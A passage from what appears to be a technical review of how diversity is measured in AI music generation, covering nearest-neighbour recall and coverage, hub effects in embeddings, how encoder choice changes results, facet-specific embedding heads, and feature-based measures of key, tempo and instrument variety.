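|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 80 steps | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Presto-S, 4 steps | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Presto-LS, 4 steps with fewer layers | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| MusicGen-Large | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Recall halved but coverage rose after the extra training that turned the base model into Presto-S. The two metrics also rank the outside models differently, since Stable Audio Open has more than twice the recall of MusicGen-Large but slightly lower coverage.

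Both can be right. With real clips again at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and $k = 1$, suppose a base model's clips lie at −3, 1.2, 4.5 and 6. Three of the four are unlike real music, so coverage is 0.5, but the clips are far apart, so recall is 1. After training, the clips lie at 0.4, 0.5, 2.4 and 2.5. They are now realistic, so coverage rises to 1, but much less spread out, so recall falls to 0. A generated clip adds to coverage only if it is close to real music, so better sound can raise coverage with no gain in variety. Density doubled in Presto-S, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

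Novack and colleagues describe Presto-LS as more diverse than Presto-S because of its higher recall. However, the gain was small, coverage fell slightly, and recall was still below the base model's. They also tried generating a batch of clips and discarding those that matched the prompt worst according to CLAP, which requires no further training. This improved the match to the prompt without harming quality, but it reduced diversity.

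The best-documented use is in symbolic music. In *Symbolic Music Loop Generation with Neural Discrete Representations*, Han, Ihm and colleagues (2022) generated eight-bar loops of bass and drums as notes. They used $k = 5$ and 10,000 samples, and averaged the scores over ten untrained encoders with random weights because no suitable trained encoder existed. MuseGAN, an older system, had the highest recall, 0.69 against 0.64 to 0.66 for their own model, but its coverage was 0.84, while theirs was 0.95, close to the ceiling of 0.969. They suspected that outliers had inflated MuseGAN's recall. When they filtered out its least loop-like output, its density and coverage both rose, as one would expect if many of the rejected loops were outliers.

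### One clip per prompt

If each prompt gets one clip, recall and coverage measure how much of the reference set the model's outputs cover across all prompts. Like FAD, they don't detect repetition within a prompt, so a generator that always returned the same clip for a given prompt could still get ordinary scores.

Generating extra clips per prompt is only a limited help in detecting repetition. If the generator returns four identical copies for each prompt and $k = 3$, every clip's three nearest neighbours are its own copies, so all the generated balls have zero radius and recall is 0. With $k = 5$, the balls reach other prompts' clips, and recall can look normal. Coverage is steadier. With $k = 5$, it is about 0.97 if 1,000 generated clips match 1,000 real ones in distribution, and about 0.67 if the generated clips are 250 such pieces with four copies each. But the tester can't tell whether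 a score of 0.67 comes from repeated pieces or from missing genres.

Computing coverage separately for each prompt would require many real recordings that fit the same prompt, which collections of captioned music rarely provide. The average distance between clips generated from one prompt measures their diversity directly and needs no real recordings.

In *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*, Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025) try to separate missing kinds of output from repetition within a kind. A kind here is a cluster of similar outputs, which in audio may contain clips from many prompts. They estimate entropy from the average logarithm of each sample's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, which falls as samples crowd together. A second quantity uses distances between real and generated samples. Their main tests were on images.

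### Sensitivity to $k$ and to the number of clips

In the first worked example, changing $k$ from 1 to 2 raises coverage from 0.5 to 1 for the same clips. Using only four clips exaggerates the effect, but it also occurs in large sets. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that a larger $k$ raised both precision and recall until they levelled off near 1, and chose $k = 3$ with 50,000 images. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) found in *Rarity Score* that a smaller $k$ left more generated face images outside every real ball.

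Comparisons at the same $k$ can still be informative, because scores at different $k$ mostly rise and fall together. For coverage, the formula also gives a principled way to choose $k$, which is to use a value at which a perfect generator would score above 0.95. Reporting results for two or three values of $k$ takes almost no extra computation, since the distances have already been calculated.

The number of clips needs the same care. With 5,000 real clips and $k = 5$, the coverage of a perfect generator goes from 0.38 with 500 clips to 0.97 with 5,000. A tuned model with more clips than its base model could therefore look more varied for that reason alone. Density has a stranger problem. Fox and colleagues showed that it tends to 1 for large samples if $k$ grows with them, largely regardless of the generator, because regions with too many generated clips balance regions with too few. (This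 holds as long as the generated clips stay within the range of the real ones.)

### Hubs

Nearest-neighbour measures assume that a clip resembles its neighbours. But in embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, some clips, called hubs, are near neighbours of many clips they don't resemble. To find hubs, researchers count how often each clip appears among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is $k$, but hubs appear far more often and some clips never appear.

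Music researchers have known about hubs for a long time because they spoil recommendations. *Content-driven Music Recommendation* (2021), a survey, describes hub songs that appear in many recommendation lists and crowd out other music. *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) concerns a system in which hubs kept over a third of the catalogue from ever being recommended.

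The cause is easiest to see in a Gaussian cloud of points. In high dimensions, two random points lie almost at right angles as seen from the centre, so by Pythagoras

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 \approx \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2.$$

A point $x$ slightly closer to the centre than the rest is therefore slightly closer to nearly every $y$. Collecting more data doesn't help, since the same is true of the next most central points.

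Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (*GICDM*, 2026) found hubs in the embeddings commonly used to evaluate generators. They list CLAP, which represents each clip with 1,024 numbers, among the encoders whose high dimension makes them prone to hubs. A generated clip at a hub falls into the neighbourhoods of many real clips and raises coverage by itself. In one set of generated bedroom images, a single image fell into the neighbourhoods of 64 real images.

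The correction stretches distances around clips in crowded regions and shrinks them around isolated ones until every real clip has about the same average distance to its neighbours. It then scales each generated clip using the real clips near it, and discards any generated clip whose scaling doesn't fit its surroundings. After this, the bedroom picture fell into only 4 neighbourhoods.

Most worryingly, clipped coverage without the correction could get the direction of a change in diversity wrong. In an image generator, guidance raised uncorrected coverage from 0.64 to 0.83, although guidance is expected to reduce diversity. With the correction, coverage fell from 0.79 to 0.55. The same test is worth running on music, where raters in the study by Cideron and colleagues clearly heard guided clips as less diverse.

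### Do all these measures fail basic checks?

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that every current measure of fidelity or diversity is flawed. They turned previously reported failures into simple tests on artificial data, added a few new tests, and ran six pairs of measures through them. Recall and coverage each passed five of the 14 tests of whether a measure broadly does its job. Coverage passed the outlier test, which recall failed. No measure was suitable for judging whether a model is good in absolute terms. Density, which is about 1 for a perfect match, reached around 200 in some high-dimensional tests with mismatched data. All the measures also changed with dataset size, many of them even at about 10,000 samples.

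The "mode dropping" tests resemble a music generator that has come to favour a few kinds of song more closely than the main "mode collapse" test does. Coverage passed both mode dropping tests, whether the clusters disappeared one at a time or all thinned out together, but recall passed only the one-at-a-time test. All six diversity measures failed the mode collapse test, in which the real data has two clusters and the generated data has one broad cluster covering both.

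Räisä and colleagues respond to the objection that toy data is unlike real data. They argue that simple tests isolate one property at a time, and that a measure that fails in an easy setting is unlikely to work in a hard one. They also respond to the objection that some of the tests may be irrelevant, arguing that a great many would have to be discarded before any measure passed. They accept that an imperfect measure can be useful, provided its users know when it fails.

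Studies of tuning only need to compare two models on the same reference set, so coverage, computed with equal numbers of clips from each model, is a reasonable choice alongside a measure of quality.

The measures are also improving. Salvy and colleagues report that recall passes 7 of the 30 criteria in this benchmark, clipped coverage passes 18, and clipped coverage with the hub correction passes 22.

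In one test, Räisä and colleagues tried twelve measures on real and generated data that differed greatly in one dimension and matched in many others. All twelve failed because the matching dimensions masked the one that differed. If tuning pushed every song to 120 beats per minute and changed nothing else, these measures could easily miss it, while a simple histogram of tempos would show it.

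## How the choice of embedding changes the result

Every measure described so far is computed from embeddings, so if the encoder discards a difference between clips, none of the measures can detect it. Computing several measures with the same encoder doesn't help, because they all miss the same differences.

### Differences that the encoder discards

An encoder learns to keep the information that helps with its training task. CLAP learned from captions, and captions such as "upbeat rock with electric guitar" rarely mention the chords or the drum pattern. Two clips that fit the same caption can therefore get similar embeddings even if their chords and drums are different. When Huang and colleagues compared encoders on deliberately damaged music, CLAP lagged behind on musicality and context, which they suggest is presumably due to its text-audio training data. An encoder trained to tag recordings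 has a similar weakness, because if a song counts as rock with or without a bridge, the encoder can predict the tag without keeping information about the arrangement.

Some training methods deliberately remove information. A common one alters a clip and teaches the encoder to give both versions the same embedding. *Masked Contrastive Pre-Training Improves Music Audio Key Detection* (2026) points out that the music encoder CLMR learned partly from pitch-shifted clips, which makes it less sensitive to key. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) addresses the similar loss of tempo information that time stretching can cause. With an encoder that is less sensitive to key, a generator that wrote everything in C major, as FolkRNN did, might get a normal diversity score.

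An encoder can also react too strongly to a minor change. In *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, Jeong (2026) altered every clip in a set and measured how much FAD rose. Relative to each encoder's largest response, raising the pitch by one semitone had nine times as much effect with VGGish as with Whisper, a speech-recognition encoder. So with VGGish, ten copies of one song in ten keys could score as somewhat diverse. Jeong tested speech and environmental sounds and left music to future work.

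### Loudness and sound quality that pass for variety

In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) gave clips random loudness levels and trained a linear model to predict the level from the CLAP embedding alone. On two collections of full songs, the predictions explained 76% and 90% of the variation in loudness. The same method explained about 76% of the variation in reverberation time in both collections. Two copies of a song that differ only in volume therefore get different embeddings.

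A linear model can detect loudness from a direction in the embedding space that contributes very little to cosine distance, so its success doesn't show how much the embeddings differ. The loudness levels also spanned 30 decibels, probably more than most generators produce. Some other encoders discard loudness completely because of how they process their input.

Bandwidth may be a bigger problem. Gui and colleagues applied five effects to 100 songs and compared how FAD changed with different encoders. With EnCodec, an encoder from an audio compression system, FAD changed greatly under distortion and low-pass filtering, which removes high frequencies. Reverberation didn't have a very strong effect on FAD with any of the encoders. *A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound* (2022) also found that low-pass filtering had a surprisingly large effect on the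 embeddings of OpenL3, an encoder trained on video soundtracks.

If a base model's clips range from muffled to bright and tuning makes them all bright, an encoder sensitive to bandwidth will show a loss of diversity even though the music is as varied as before. Testers can bring all clips to the same loudness before encoding them, as Jeong did, but bandwidth has no equally simple fix. They can check an encoder by making several copies of one clip with different filtering, loudness and reverberation, then measuring the distances between the copies. If the copies are nearly as far apart as different songs, the encoder is a poor choice for measuring variety.

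### Embeddings in a narrow cone

The high similarities that compress Vendi scores occur because the embeddings lie in a narrow cone. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found an average similarity of at least 0.2 between randomly chosen vectors in every layer of the speech encoders it tested. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found that, in the speech encoder wav2vec2, similarities within a recording were distributed much like those between recordings.

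There is evidence of this for music too. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, computed cosine similarities between generated music and the songs in a training collection. They divided the square of the average similarity by the average squared similarity. This ratio is 1 if all the similarities are the same and 0 if they average out to zero. It was 0.801 for CLAP and 0.002 for MERT. Most of a typical CLAP similarity in this test was therefore an offset that did not depend on the song being compared.

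MERT isn't always free of crowding, though. Roy, Liang and Herremans (2026), in *MERIT*, tested it on triplets of clips in which the second clip shared the first one's melody and the third didn't. The matching clip was closer to the first by an average of only 0.034 in cosine distance. But it was closer in 79% of triplets, so a tiny difference in distance can still reflect a real musical difference. The two teams' results may differ because they used different layers of the network or processed the embeddings differently.

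One remedy is to subtract a mean embedding from every clip's embedding and rescale the results to length 1. The mean has to come from a fixed collection of real music and be the same for both models. Subtracting each model's own mean would make $m$ roughly zero. Because the total spread is $T = 1 - \lVert m\rVert^2$, every model would then score about 1, even one whose clips were nearly identical.

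### Windows and averaging

A bar of four beats at 120 beats per minute lasts two seconds, but VGGish processes slightly less than one second of audio at a time. Its embeddings can reflect the presence of drums, but no window contains a full bar of the drum pattern. For this reason, *Measuring audio prompt adherence with distribution-based embedding distances* (Grachten, 2024) uses five-second windows to measure whether an accompaniment fits a piece of music.

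Averaging over time doesn't always erase the order of events, though. Many encoders process the whole clip before producing a vector for each moment, so each vector can carry information about what comes before and after it. Jeong reversed clips or cut them into chunks of 0.1 to 1 second and shuffled them. On a scale where 1 is the encoder's strongest response to any alteration, FAD's response was 0.50 for Whisper, 0.14 for VGGish and 0.04 for EnCodec, although all three used the same averaging over time. A tester can run the same check on music by shuffling the bars of each clip. If the embeddings hardly change, a diversity score from that encoder won't reflect how pieces develop.

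### Two encoders that rank the models in opposite orders

Suppose a base model returns four clips for the prompt "upbeat dance track". Two are led by guitar and two by organ, and all four have different beats. A tuned model returns four clips with the same beat, but each is led by a different instrument: guitar, organ, trumpet or piano. Two encoders embed the clips. One responds only to timbre, the characteristic sound of the instruments, and the other only to rhythm. Each encoder gives two clips the same embedding if they match in the property it responds to, and embeddings at right angles if they don't.

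| | Timbre: average distance | Timbre: Vendi score | Rhythm: average distance | Rhythm: Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.67 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Tuned model | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Tuning doubled the effective number of clips as measured with the timbre encoder, but reduced it to one as measured with the rhythm encoder. Both results are correct, but a study that used only one encoder would report either a clear gain in diversity or a total collapse.

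Real encoders mix properties such as timbre and rhythm. Let the similarity of two clips be $w$ times their timbre similarity plus $1-w$ times their rhythm similarity. The average distance is then $1 - w/3$ for the base model and $w$ for the tuned model, so the tuned model looks more diverse by this measure when $w$ is above 0.75. The tuned model has the higher Vendi score when $w$ is above about 0.61. Between these two values, the measures disagree even though they use the same embeddings. Developers of general-purpose encoders don't set $w$ during training or publish its value.

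Timbre seems to influence the embeddings more than rhythm does. Han, Panahi and Tatar tested how well musical features could predict the main axis along which each encoder ranked songs. For MERT, the correlation was 0.90 with timbre features and 0.32 with rhythm features. For CLAP, it was 0.49 and 0.24. These figures depend on how well the features describe timbre and rhythm, and rhythm is difficult to extract from a full mix. Still, a diversity measure using either encoder could plausibly miss that a tuned model had settled on one beat.

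### Which encoders agree with listeners on quality

The best-known comparison of encoders for generated music is by Gui and colleagues, who tested eight encoders, several in more than one version. They also compared three reference sets: MusicCaps, FMA-Pop (4,230 popular songs from a wide range of genres), and the smaller studio-quality set from the section on FAD. They scored each song by comparing its windows with the whole reference set.

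The first test used the 5% of MusicCaps excerpts with the highest distances and the 5% with the lowest, and checked them against GPT-4's quality labels. CLAP encoders did best overall. VGGish predicted musical quality only slightly better than chance.

For the second test, ten Microsoft employees or interns rated 300 ten-second excerpts for acoustic and musical quality. The excerpts were 150 real recordings and 50 clips each from MusicGen, MusicLM and Mubert, a commercial generator. Gui and colleagues calculated the correlation between distance and rating separately for each source, and charted the results without listing the values. Distances computed with CLAP encoders again correlated best with the ratings, while VGGish distances correlated poorly with both. With CLAP, distance to the studio-quality reference set predicted musical quality better than distance to MusicCaps did.

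Gui and colleagues also listened to the most extreme cases. With VGGish and MusicCaps, a common combination, four of the five excerpts with the highest distance were bagpipe music. They suspect that very recognizable sounds get unusual embeddings. This would also distort a diversity score, since one bagpipe clip could add more spread than several quite different guitar pieces.

The ranking of encoders changes with the material. Tailleur, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested environmental sounds such as rain, footsteps and gunshots in *Correlation of Fréchet Audio Distance With Human Perception of Environmental Audio*. The sounds came from nine generators and were rated by 91 people. The distance agreed best with these ratings when computed with a version of PANNs, a family of classifiers trained on AudioSet, which gave a rank correlation above 0.5. VGGish stayed below 0.1, and the music encoder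 MERT was also very weak. The number of dimensions doesn't explain the differences, because reducing all embeddings to 128 dimensions lowered the correlations by only about 0.01. Results also varied a lot between kinds of sound, but these figures are very uncertain because each category had only nine generators.

*Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (Biswas and Villemoes, 2025) later compared distances with the ratings of 66 listeners for lossy-compressed speech and music.

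| Encoder | Music, Gui and colleagues | Environmental sound, Tailleur and colleagues | Compressed audio, Biswas and Villemoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP from Microsoft | Among the best | Second best | 0.54 |
| CLAP from LAION, music version | Among the best | Weaker | 0.85 |
| VGGish | Poor | Below 0.1 | Not tested |

The studies use different kinds of correlation, so only the order within each column is meaningful. Microsoft's version of CLAP did better than LAION's music version on environmental sounds but clearly worse on compressed audio, so a method description that mentions CLAP without specifying the version is insufficient.

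All three studies asked listeners about quality or fit, and none asked whether a set of clips was varied. The two tasks can even call for opposite properties. An encoder for judging quality should react to hiss, while an encoder for judging variety should preferably ignore it, so that a noisy copy of a song still counts as a copy. Jeong treats Whisper's weak response to noise as a defect, but in a diversity measure it would be an advantage. (Whisper may still be a bad choice for music, since it learned to transcribe speech.)

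The suitable test would be to collect human judgments of diversity and check which encoder reproduces them. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) did this for the Vendi score on images and found no significant difference in accuracy between the approaches it compared, but the test needs to be done separately for music.

### MAD Speech: one embedding for each kind of variety

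Instead of looking for one good encoder, Futeral, Agostinelli and colleagues (2024), in *MAD Speech*, built a separate one for each of five facets of speech: voice, gender, emotion, accent and background noise. (The name has no connection with MAUVE Audio Divergence or MADlibs.)

SpeechSim, a general encoder, learned to place different excerpts from the same utterance close together. A separate small network, or head, was trained on top of it for each facet, using labelled recordings. The emotion head, for example, learned to place two angry utterances close together and an angry and a sad one far apart. Diversity is the average cosine distance between a head's outputs, or their Vendi score.

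The measures were tested on sets of real recordings whose diversity was known in advance. For voices, each set had 200 utterances from 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 33 speakers of one gender. There were 100 random sets for each level of diversity, and each measure was judged by the rank correlation between its score and the known level. The table shows the results with the Vendi score, where 1 means that the score always put the levels in the right order. HuBERT is a widely used speech encoder. Cells with two values refer to two test collections.

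| Facet | HuBERT | SpeechSim | SpeechSim with the facet's head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | −0.45, 0.01 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.22, 0.00 | 0.13, 0.16 | 0.71, 0.74 |
| Emotion | 0.68, 0.73 | 0.82, 0.86 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| Accent | 0.53 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Background noise | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

With HuBERT, sets of male voices tended to get lower diversity scores when they contained more speakers, when the scores should have risen. The score alone would not reveal this error to a researcher who chose HuBERT because it was popular. The heads helped most with gender and accent but did not help with background noise. For gender, the average distance worked better than the Vendi score, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.95.

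Futeral and colleagues also tested a real version of the toy case, making sets more mixed in gender while cutting the number of speakers from 30 to 2. With plain SpeechSim, the average distance fell as gender diversity rose (a correlation of −0.71), because losing speakers lowered the distance more than mixing genders raised it. With the gender head, the correlation was about 0.8.

The next comparison used two speech generators, AudioLM and the faster SoundStorm, to produce 128 versions of each of 64 utterances. SoundStorm's versions were more diverse in voice for every utterance, but AudioLM's were more diverse in gender for 62.5% of the utterances, a difference that a single diversity score would have hidden.

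The heads depend on their labels. A head trained on emotion labels from one collection of recordings reached only 0.32 on another with almost entirely different emotion categories. The known levels also come from labels and speaker counts, so the tests don't establish how much scores must differ for listeners to notice. More recently, *Beyond Controllability* (2026) applied the same approach to a single facet, measuring speaker diversity in text-to-speech with embeddings designed to tell speakers apart.

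### A possible version for music

Roy and colleagues have built much of what a musical version would need, although they designed it to find similar songs. Their system adds three heads to MERT, for melody, rhythm and timbre. Real songs rarely share just one of these properties, so the researchers used a music generator to produce clips that follow a given melody or drum track in a different style. For timbre, they used recordings of single instruments.

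They tested each head on held-out triplets, where chance is 50%.

| Encoder | Melody | Rhythm | Timbre |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERT | 79.2% | 83.4% | 87.4% |
| CLAP | 78.5% | 87.5% | 94.5% |
| Melody head | 99.9% | 58.4% | 60.4% |
| Rhythm head | 47.7% | 100.0% | 71.6% |
| Timbre head | 55.3% | 69.5% | 99.6% |

The near-perfect scores come from clips made the same way as the training data. On real ballroom dance recordings, the rhythm head matched clips of the same dance in 88% of triplets, against 78% for plain MERT and 55% for the melody head. That is good evidence for the rhythm head. The melody head did less well on real cover versions, scoring 63% against plain MERT's 66%.

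The separation is also incomplete. Fifteen music experts rated pairs that were meant to share only a melody, and gave them 60 out of 100 for similar melody and 53 for similar rhythm. The rhythm head's 47.7% on melody means it places clips with the same melody slightly farther apart than clips with different melodies. A generator that kept repeating a tune could therefore score slightly higher on rhythm diversity.

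Nobody has yet tested these heads as diversity measures. The method of Futeral and colleagues would be easy to adapt. One could draw sets of ballroom recordings from one to eight dances and check whether the rhythm score rises with the number of dances while the timbre score stays roughly level.

### When the reward and the measure share an encoder

Some reward models use CLAP to score how well a clip fits its prompt. Measuring diversity with CLAP after such training builds in a loss. Suppose every clip's embedding has cosine similarity $a$ with the prompt's text embedding $t$. Each clip can then be written as

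$$e_i = a\,t + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;r_i,$$

where $r_i$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $t$. The distance between two clips is

$$d(e_i, e_j) = (1-a^2)\,d(r_i, r_j).$$

If tuning raises $a$ from 0.3 to 0.5, the factor $1-a^2$ falls from 0.91 to 0.75. All the distances shrink by about 18%, even if the clips differ as much as before in every direction other than $t$. Listeners may hear part of this drop as less variety, or they may only hear clips that fit the prompt better. Measuring the distances again with an encoder that was not used in the reward can help distinguish these two cases.

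When the reward is diversity itself, the bias goes the other way. *DRAGON* used the same CLAP-based Vendi score as the reward and as the measure of success on 2,185 test clips. The score also rose on clips outside the training batches, but the gain may not be musical, because training could have raised the score through anything CLAP responds to, including loudness and reverberation. A later section reports results from other encoders.

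Using the same encoder for the reward model and the diversity score can also hide a loss of diversity. If the encoder doesn't register rhythm, the reward doesn't favor keeping different beats, and the score won't show that they have disappeared. Switching from one version of CLAP to another is only a weak safeguard, since both learned from recordings and captions and probably miss many of the same things.

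### Using several encoders

A study of tuning should use several encoders with different training tasks, and choose them before seeing any results. CLAP and MERT are an obvious choice, and the rhythm head from Roy and colleagues would cover rhythm, which both may underweight. The study should also report which layer of each encoder supplied the embeddings. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that FAD scores aren't comparable across papers because encoders and reference sets differ, and the same is true of diversity scores. Some music studies already report results from more than one encoder. *The Name-Free Gap* (2025), for instance, gives FAD with both VGGish and CLAP.

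Averaging FAD scores across encoders can mislead because their ranges differ widely. In Jeong's tests, FAD reached 148.8 with EnCodec and barely 1 with CLAP, so EnCodec would determine almost all of a plain average of the two. Li, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Emotion Bias in Music Emotion Recognition and Generation*, averaged FAD over many encoders to reduce the bias of any single one. In their study, EnCodec was also among the worst encoders for predicting how positive or negative a piece sounds, explaining 10% of the variation compared with 57% for Microsoft's CLAP.

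The two reference points suggested for the Vendi score, duplicates and unrelated real recordings, can also put distances from different encoders on a common scale. With $d_{\text{copy}}$ for the average distance between altered copies of the same recording and $d_{\text{real}}$ for the average distance between unrelated recordings, the scaled diversity is

$$\frac{\bar d - d_{\text{copy}}}{d_{\text{real}} - d_{\text{copy}}}.$$

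Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | $d_{\text{copy}}$ | $d_{\text{real}}$ | Base model | Tuned model | Scaled diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.50 → 0.38 |
| Encoder B | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.50 → 0.30 |

The raw loss is larger with encoder A, but the scaled loss is larger with encoder B, whose embeddings are closer together. Keating and colleagues similarly plotted the CLAP diversity of three generators against a line for real songs. Their line suits comparisons across prompts. For clips from a single prompt, real recordings of one genre are a fairer upper reference point, because ten clips generated from "rock song" shouldn't be expected to vary as much as a whole music collection.

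If all the encoders show a loss of diversity, the loss is unlikely to be an artifact of one encoder. If their results differ, the separate results are more informative than a majority vote, especially when two of three encoders are versions of CLAP. The tester can then listen to pairs of clips that are close together with one encoder and far apart with another. In the toy case, those pairs would have different instruments and the same beat.

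## Measuring variety in keys, tempos, instruments and dynamics

A program can often measure repetition that a listener would notice, such as the same beat in all of a generator's dance tracks, without using an embedding. It extracts named musical features from each clip, such as tempo, key and instruments, and the researcher compares how these features vary in two sets of clips. The results are easier to interpret than embedding distances because they identify which feature has become less varied. For example, a researcher might find that a tuned model uses four keys while its base model used fifteen.

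### Distances within and between sets of melodies

Yang and Lerch (2018), in *On the evaluation of generative models in music*, proposed a standard set of features for generated melodies. They worked with notes rather than audio, so a program could compute the features without error. The pitch features include the number of different pitches and the range from lowest to highest. The rhythm features include the number of notes and the share of notes of each length.

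A set's diversity in each feature was measured as the average of its intra-set distances, which are the Euclidean distances between every two melodies in the set. This is the average pairwise distance from earlier sections, computed on a musical feature instead of an embedding.

They tried it on MidiNet, a generator trained on 526 eight-bar melodies. They compared 100 of the training melodies with 100 generated by each of two versions. Version 2 had an extra training objective to make it follow the patterns in the data more closely.

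| Average distance between two melodies | Training data | MidiNet 1 | MidiNet 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different pitches | 2.53 | 2.37 | 2.21 |
| Pitch range in semitones | 4.73 | 1.80 | 3.01 |
| Number of notes | 12.36 | 5.09 | 6.09 |
| Shares of note lengths | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

Both versions kept most of the variety in the number of pitches but lost more than half of the variety in the number of notes and in note lengths. Yang and Lerch suggest using the method to detect mode collapse.

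The intra-set distance measures differences between pieces, not variety within them. When Yang and Lerch compared folk tunes with jazz melodies, jazz was more diverse in nearly every feature, but the folk tunes differed more from one another in note lengths (0.77, against 0.61 for jazz). Jazz melodies had more varied rhythms within each song, which made them more alike as a group.

Yang and Lerch also computed inter-set distances, from each generated melody to each training melody. They smoothed these and the training set's intra-set distances into two curves, then compared the curves by their KL divergence and by their overlapping area, which runs from 0 to 1. Sometimes one measure improves while the other gets worse. From MidiNet 1 to MidiNet 2, for example, the overlap for pitch classes improved from 0.56 to 0.81, but the divergence got slightly worse.

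The overlap is also insensitive to collapse. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve in the training data, and a generator always returns the same melody, whose value for that feature equals the training average. Its distances to the training melodies are only 29% shorter than the distances among the training melodies, and the overlap is still 0.83. The generator's own intra-set average is 0, which reveals the collapse, so a study of variety should report that figure.

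In *StemGen*, Parker, Spijkervet and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to audio, where software has to estimate the notes, beats, chords and key. They computed the KL divergence from real music for eleven features and averaged the results into one score. The average is convenient for tuning a system, but it doesn't show which feature changed or whether that feature became more or less varied.

### Describing a single feature

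*Music Circuit* (2026) examines a generator that can plan a song as a written score, whose header states the key, metre and tempo. Researchers can read these directly instead of estimating them from sound, which makes the data unusually clean for showing how the common tools work. The generator set the same 69 lyrics in each of five styles, and once more with no style given.

A simple measure of variety in a numeric attribute such as tempo is the range between two quantiles. The middle half of the electric blues scores had tempos from 85 to 88 beats per minute, a range of 3. With no style given, the middle half ran from 85 to 120, a range of 35. By this measure, the blues tempos were about 9% as spread out.

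A range between quantiles can miss a loss of variety. If half of a model's songs were at exactly 90 beats per minute and half at exactly 130, the range would be wide although the model used only two tempos. The range also excludes the extremes, so researchers measure the tails separately. They find the value below which 5% of real music falls, then divide the share of generated clips below that value by 5%. A result of 1 matches real music, and 0.2 means that such extreme clips are a fifth as common in the model's output as in real music. The calculation for the upper tail is the same, using the value above which 5% of real music falls.

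For categories such as keys, the natural measure is the effective number from ecology, which the Vendi score imitates:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of clips in category $i$. Of the 69 blues scores, 59 were in G minor, 8 in D minor and 2 in D-sharp minor. The effective number of keys is 1.6, out of a possible 24 major and minor keys.

Two further tools measure how far apart two distributions are. Total variation distance is for categories, and is half the sum of the differences between their shares:

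$$\text{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

The distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. *Music Circuit* reports 57 country scores in 4/4 and 12 in 2/4, and 34 blues scores in 4/4 and 35 in 6/8. The distance in metre between these two styles is 0.51. The distance between country and contemporary pop, which differ by one score, is 0.01.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance does the same for numbers. It is the largest gap between the two sets in the share of clips at or below any given value. If 50% of real songs and 20% of generated songs have a tempo of 100 beats per minute or less, and the gap is no larger at any other tempo, the distance is 0.3. Like FAD, neither distance shows the direction of the difference, so a large value can mean too little variety, too much, or just a shift.

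The measures from earlier sections also work for categories such as key. If two clips have distance 0 when they share a key and 1 when they don't, the average distance is the share of pairs in different keys, which is 26% for the blues scores. The split into within-prompt and cross-prompt spread then works the same way for keys as for embeddings.

### Three generators and five kinds of prompt

Keating and colleagues applied these tools to audio on a large scale in *MADlibs*. They tested the open models MusicGen Large, ACE-Step 1.5 and DiffRhythm 1.2, and compared them with real music from Song Describer and MTG-Jamendo, a large open collection of tagged recordings.

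The study used five strategies to produce prompts, which differ greatly in variety, and drew 10,000 prompts with each. The least varied strategy repeats a blank prompt. A keyword mix yields only 64 different prompts, while a probabilistic grammar, which assembles phrases by random rules, yields far more varied ones. If the variety of the music came mainly from the prompts, the grammar should have produced much more varied music than the keywords did.

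For each musical feature, Keating and colleagues used Kolmogorov–Smirnov or total variation distance to compare outputs between prompt strategies and between models. They then divided the distances between prompt strategies by the distances between models. A ratio below 1 means that changing the model changed that feature more than changing the prompt strategy did.

| Distance compared | Ratio without the blank prompt | Ratio with the blank prompt |
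|---|---|---|
| Median over pairs | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Mean over pairs | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Largest over pairs | 0.78 | 0.95 |

On average, changing the prompt strategy shifted the features about a third to a half as much as changing the model did. All the differences were statistically significant. But the largest shift between strategies, shown in the bottom row, was close to the largest shift between models, especially with the blank prompt, which changed MusicGen's output most clearly.

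Keating and colleagues suggest that careful or expressive prompting may do less than users expect, but their evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison ignores which clip came from which prompt. If half the prompts in both a plain and an elaborate set asked for guitar and the other half for piano, a model that followed every prompt perfectly would produce the same mix of instruments from both sets, and the distance between the two mixes would be zero. The result does show that more varied wording didn't widen the overall range of music. Testing whether users can steer a model would require asking for something specific, such as a song in C-sharp minor, and counting how often the model produces it.

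### What the models favoured

All three models overused common keys such as C and G major. ACE-Step almost never produced some keys, whichever strategy supplied the prompts. Piano, drums and bass guitar made up a larger share of the instruments in the generated music than in Jamendo. ACE-Step seldom produced synthesizers or electric guitars, while the other two models often did.

The generated pieces also tended to have few instruments. Pieces with as few instruments as the sparsest 5% of Song Describer were more than 2.5 times as common in every model's output as in that dataset, and two of the three models produced too few pieces with very many instruments.

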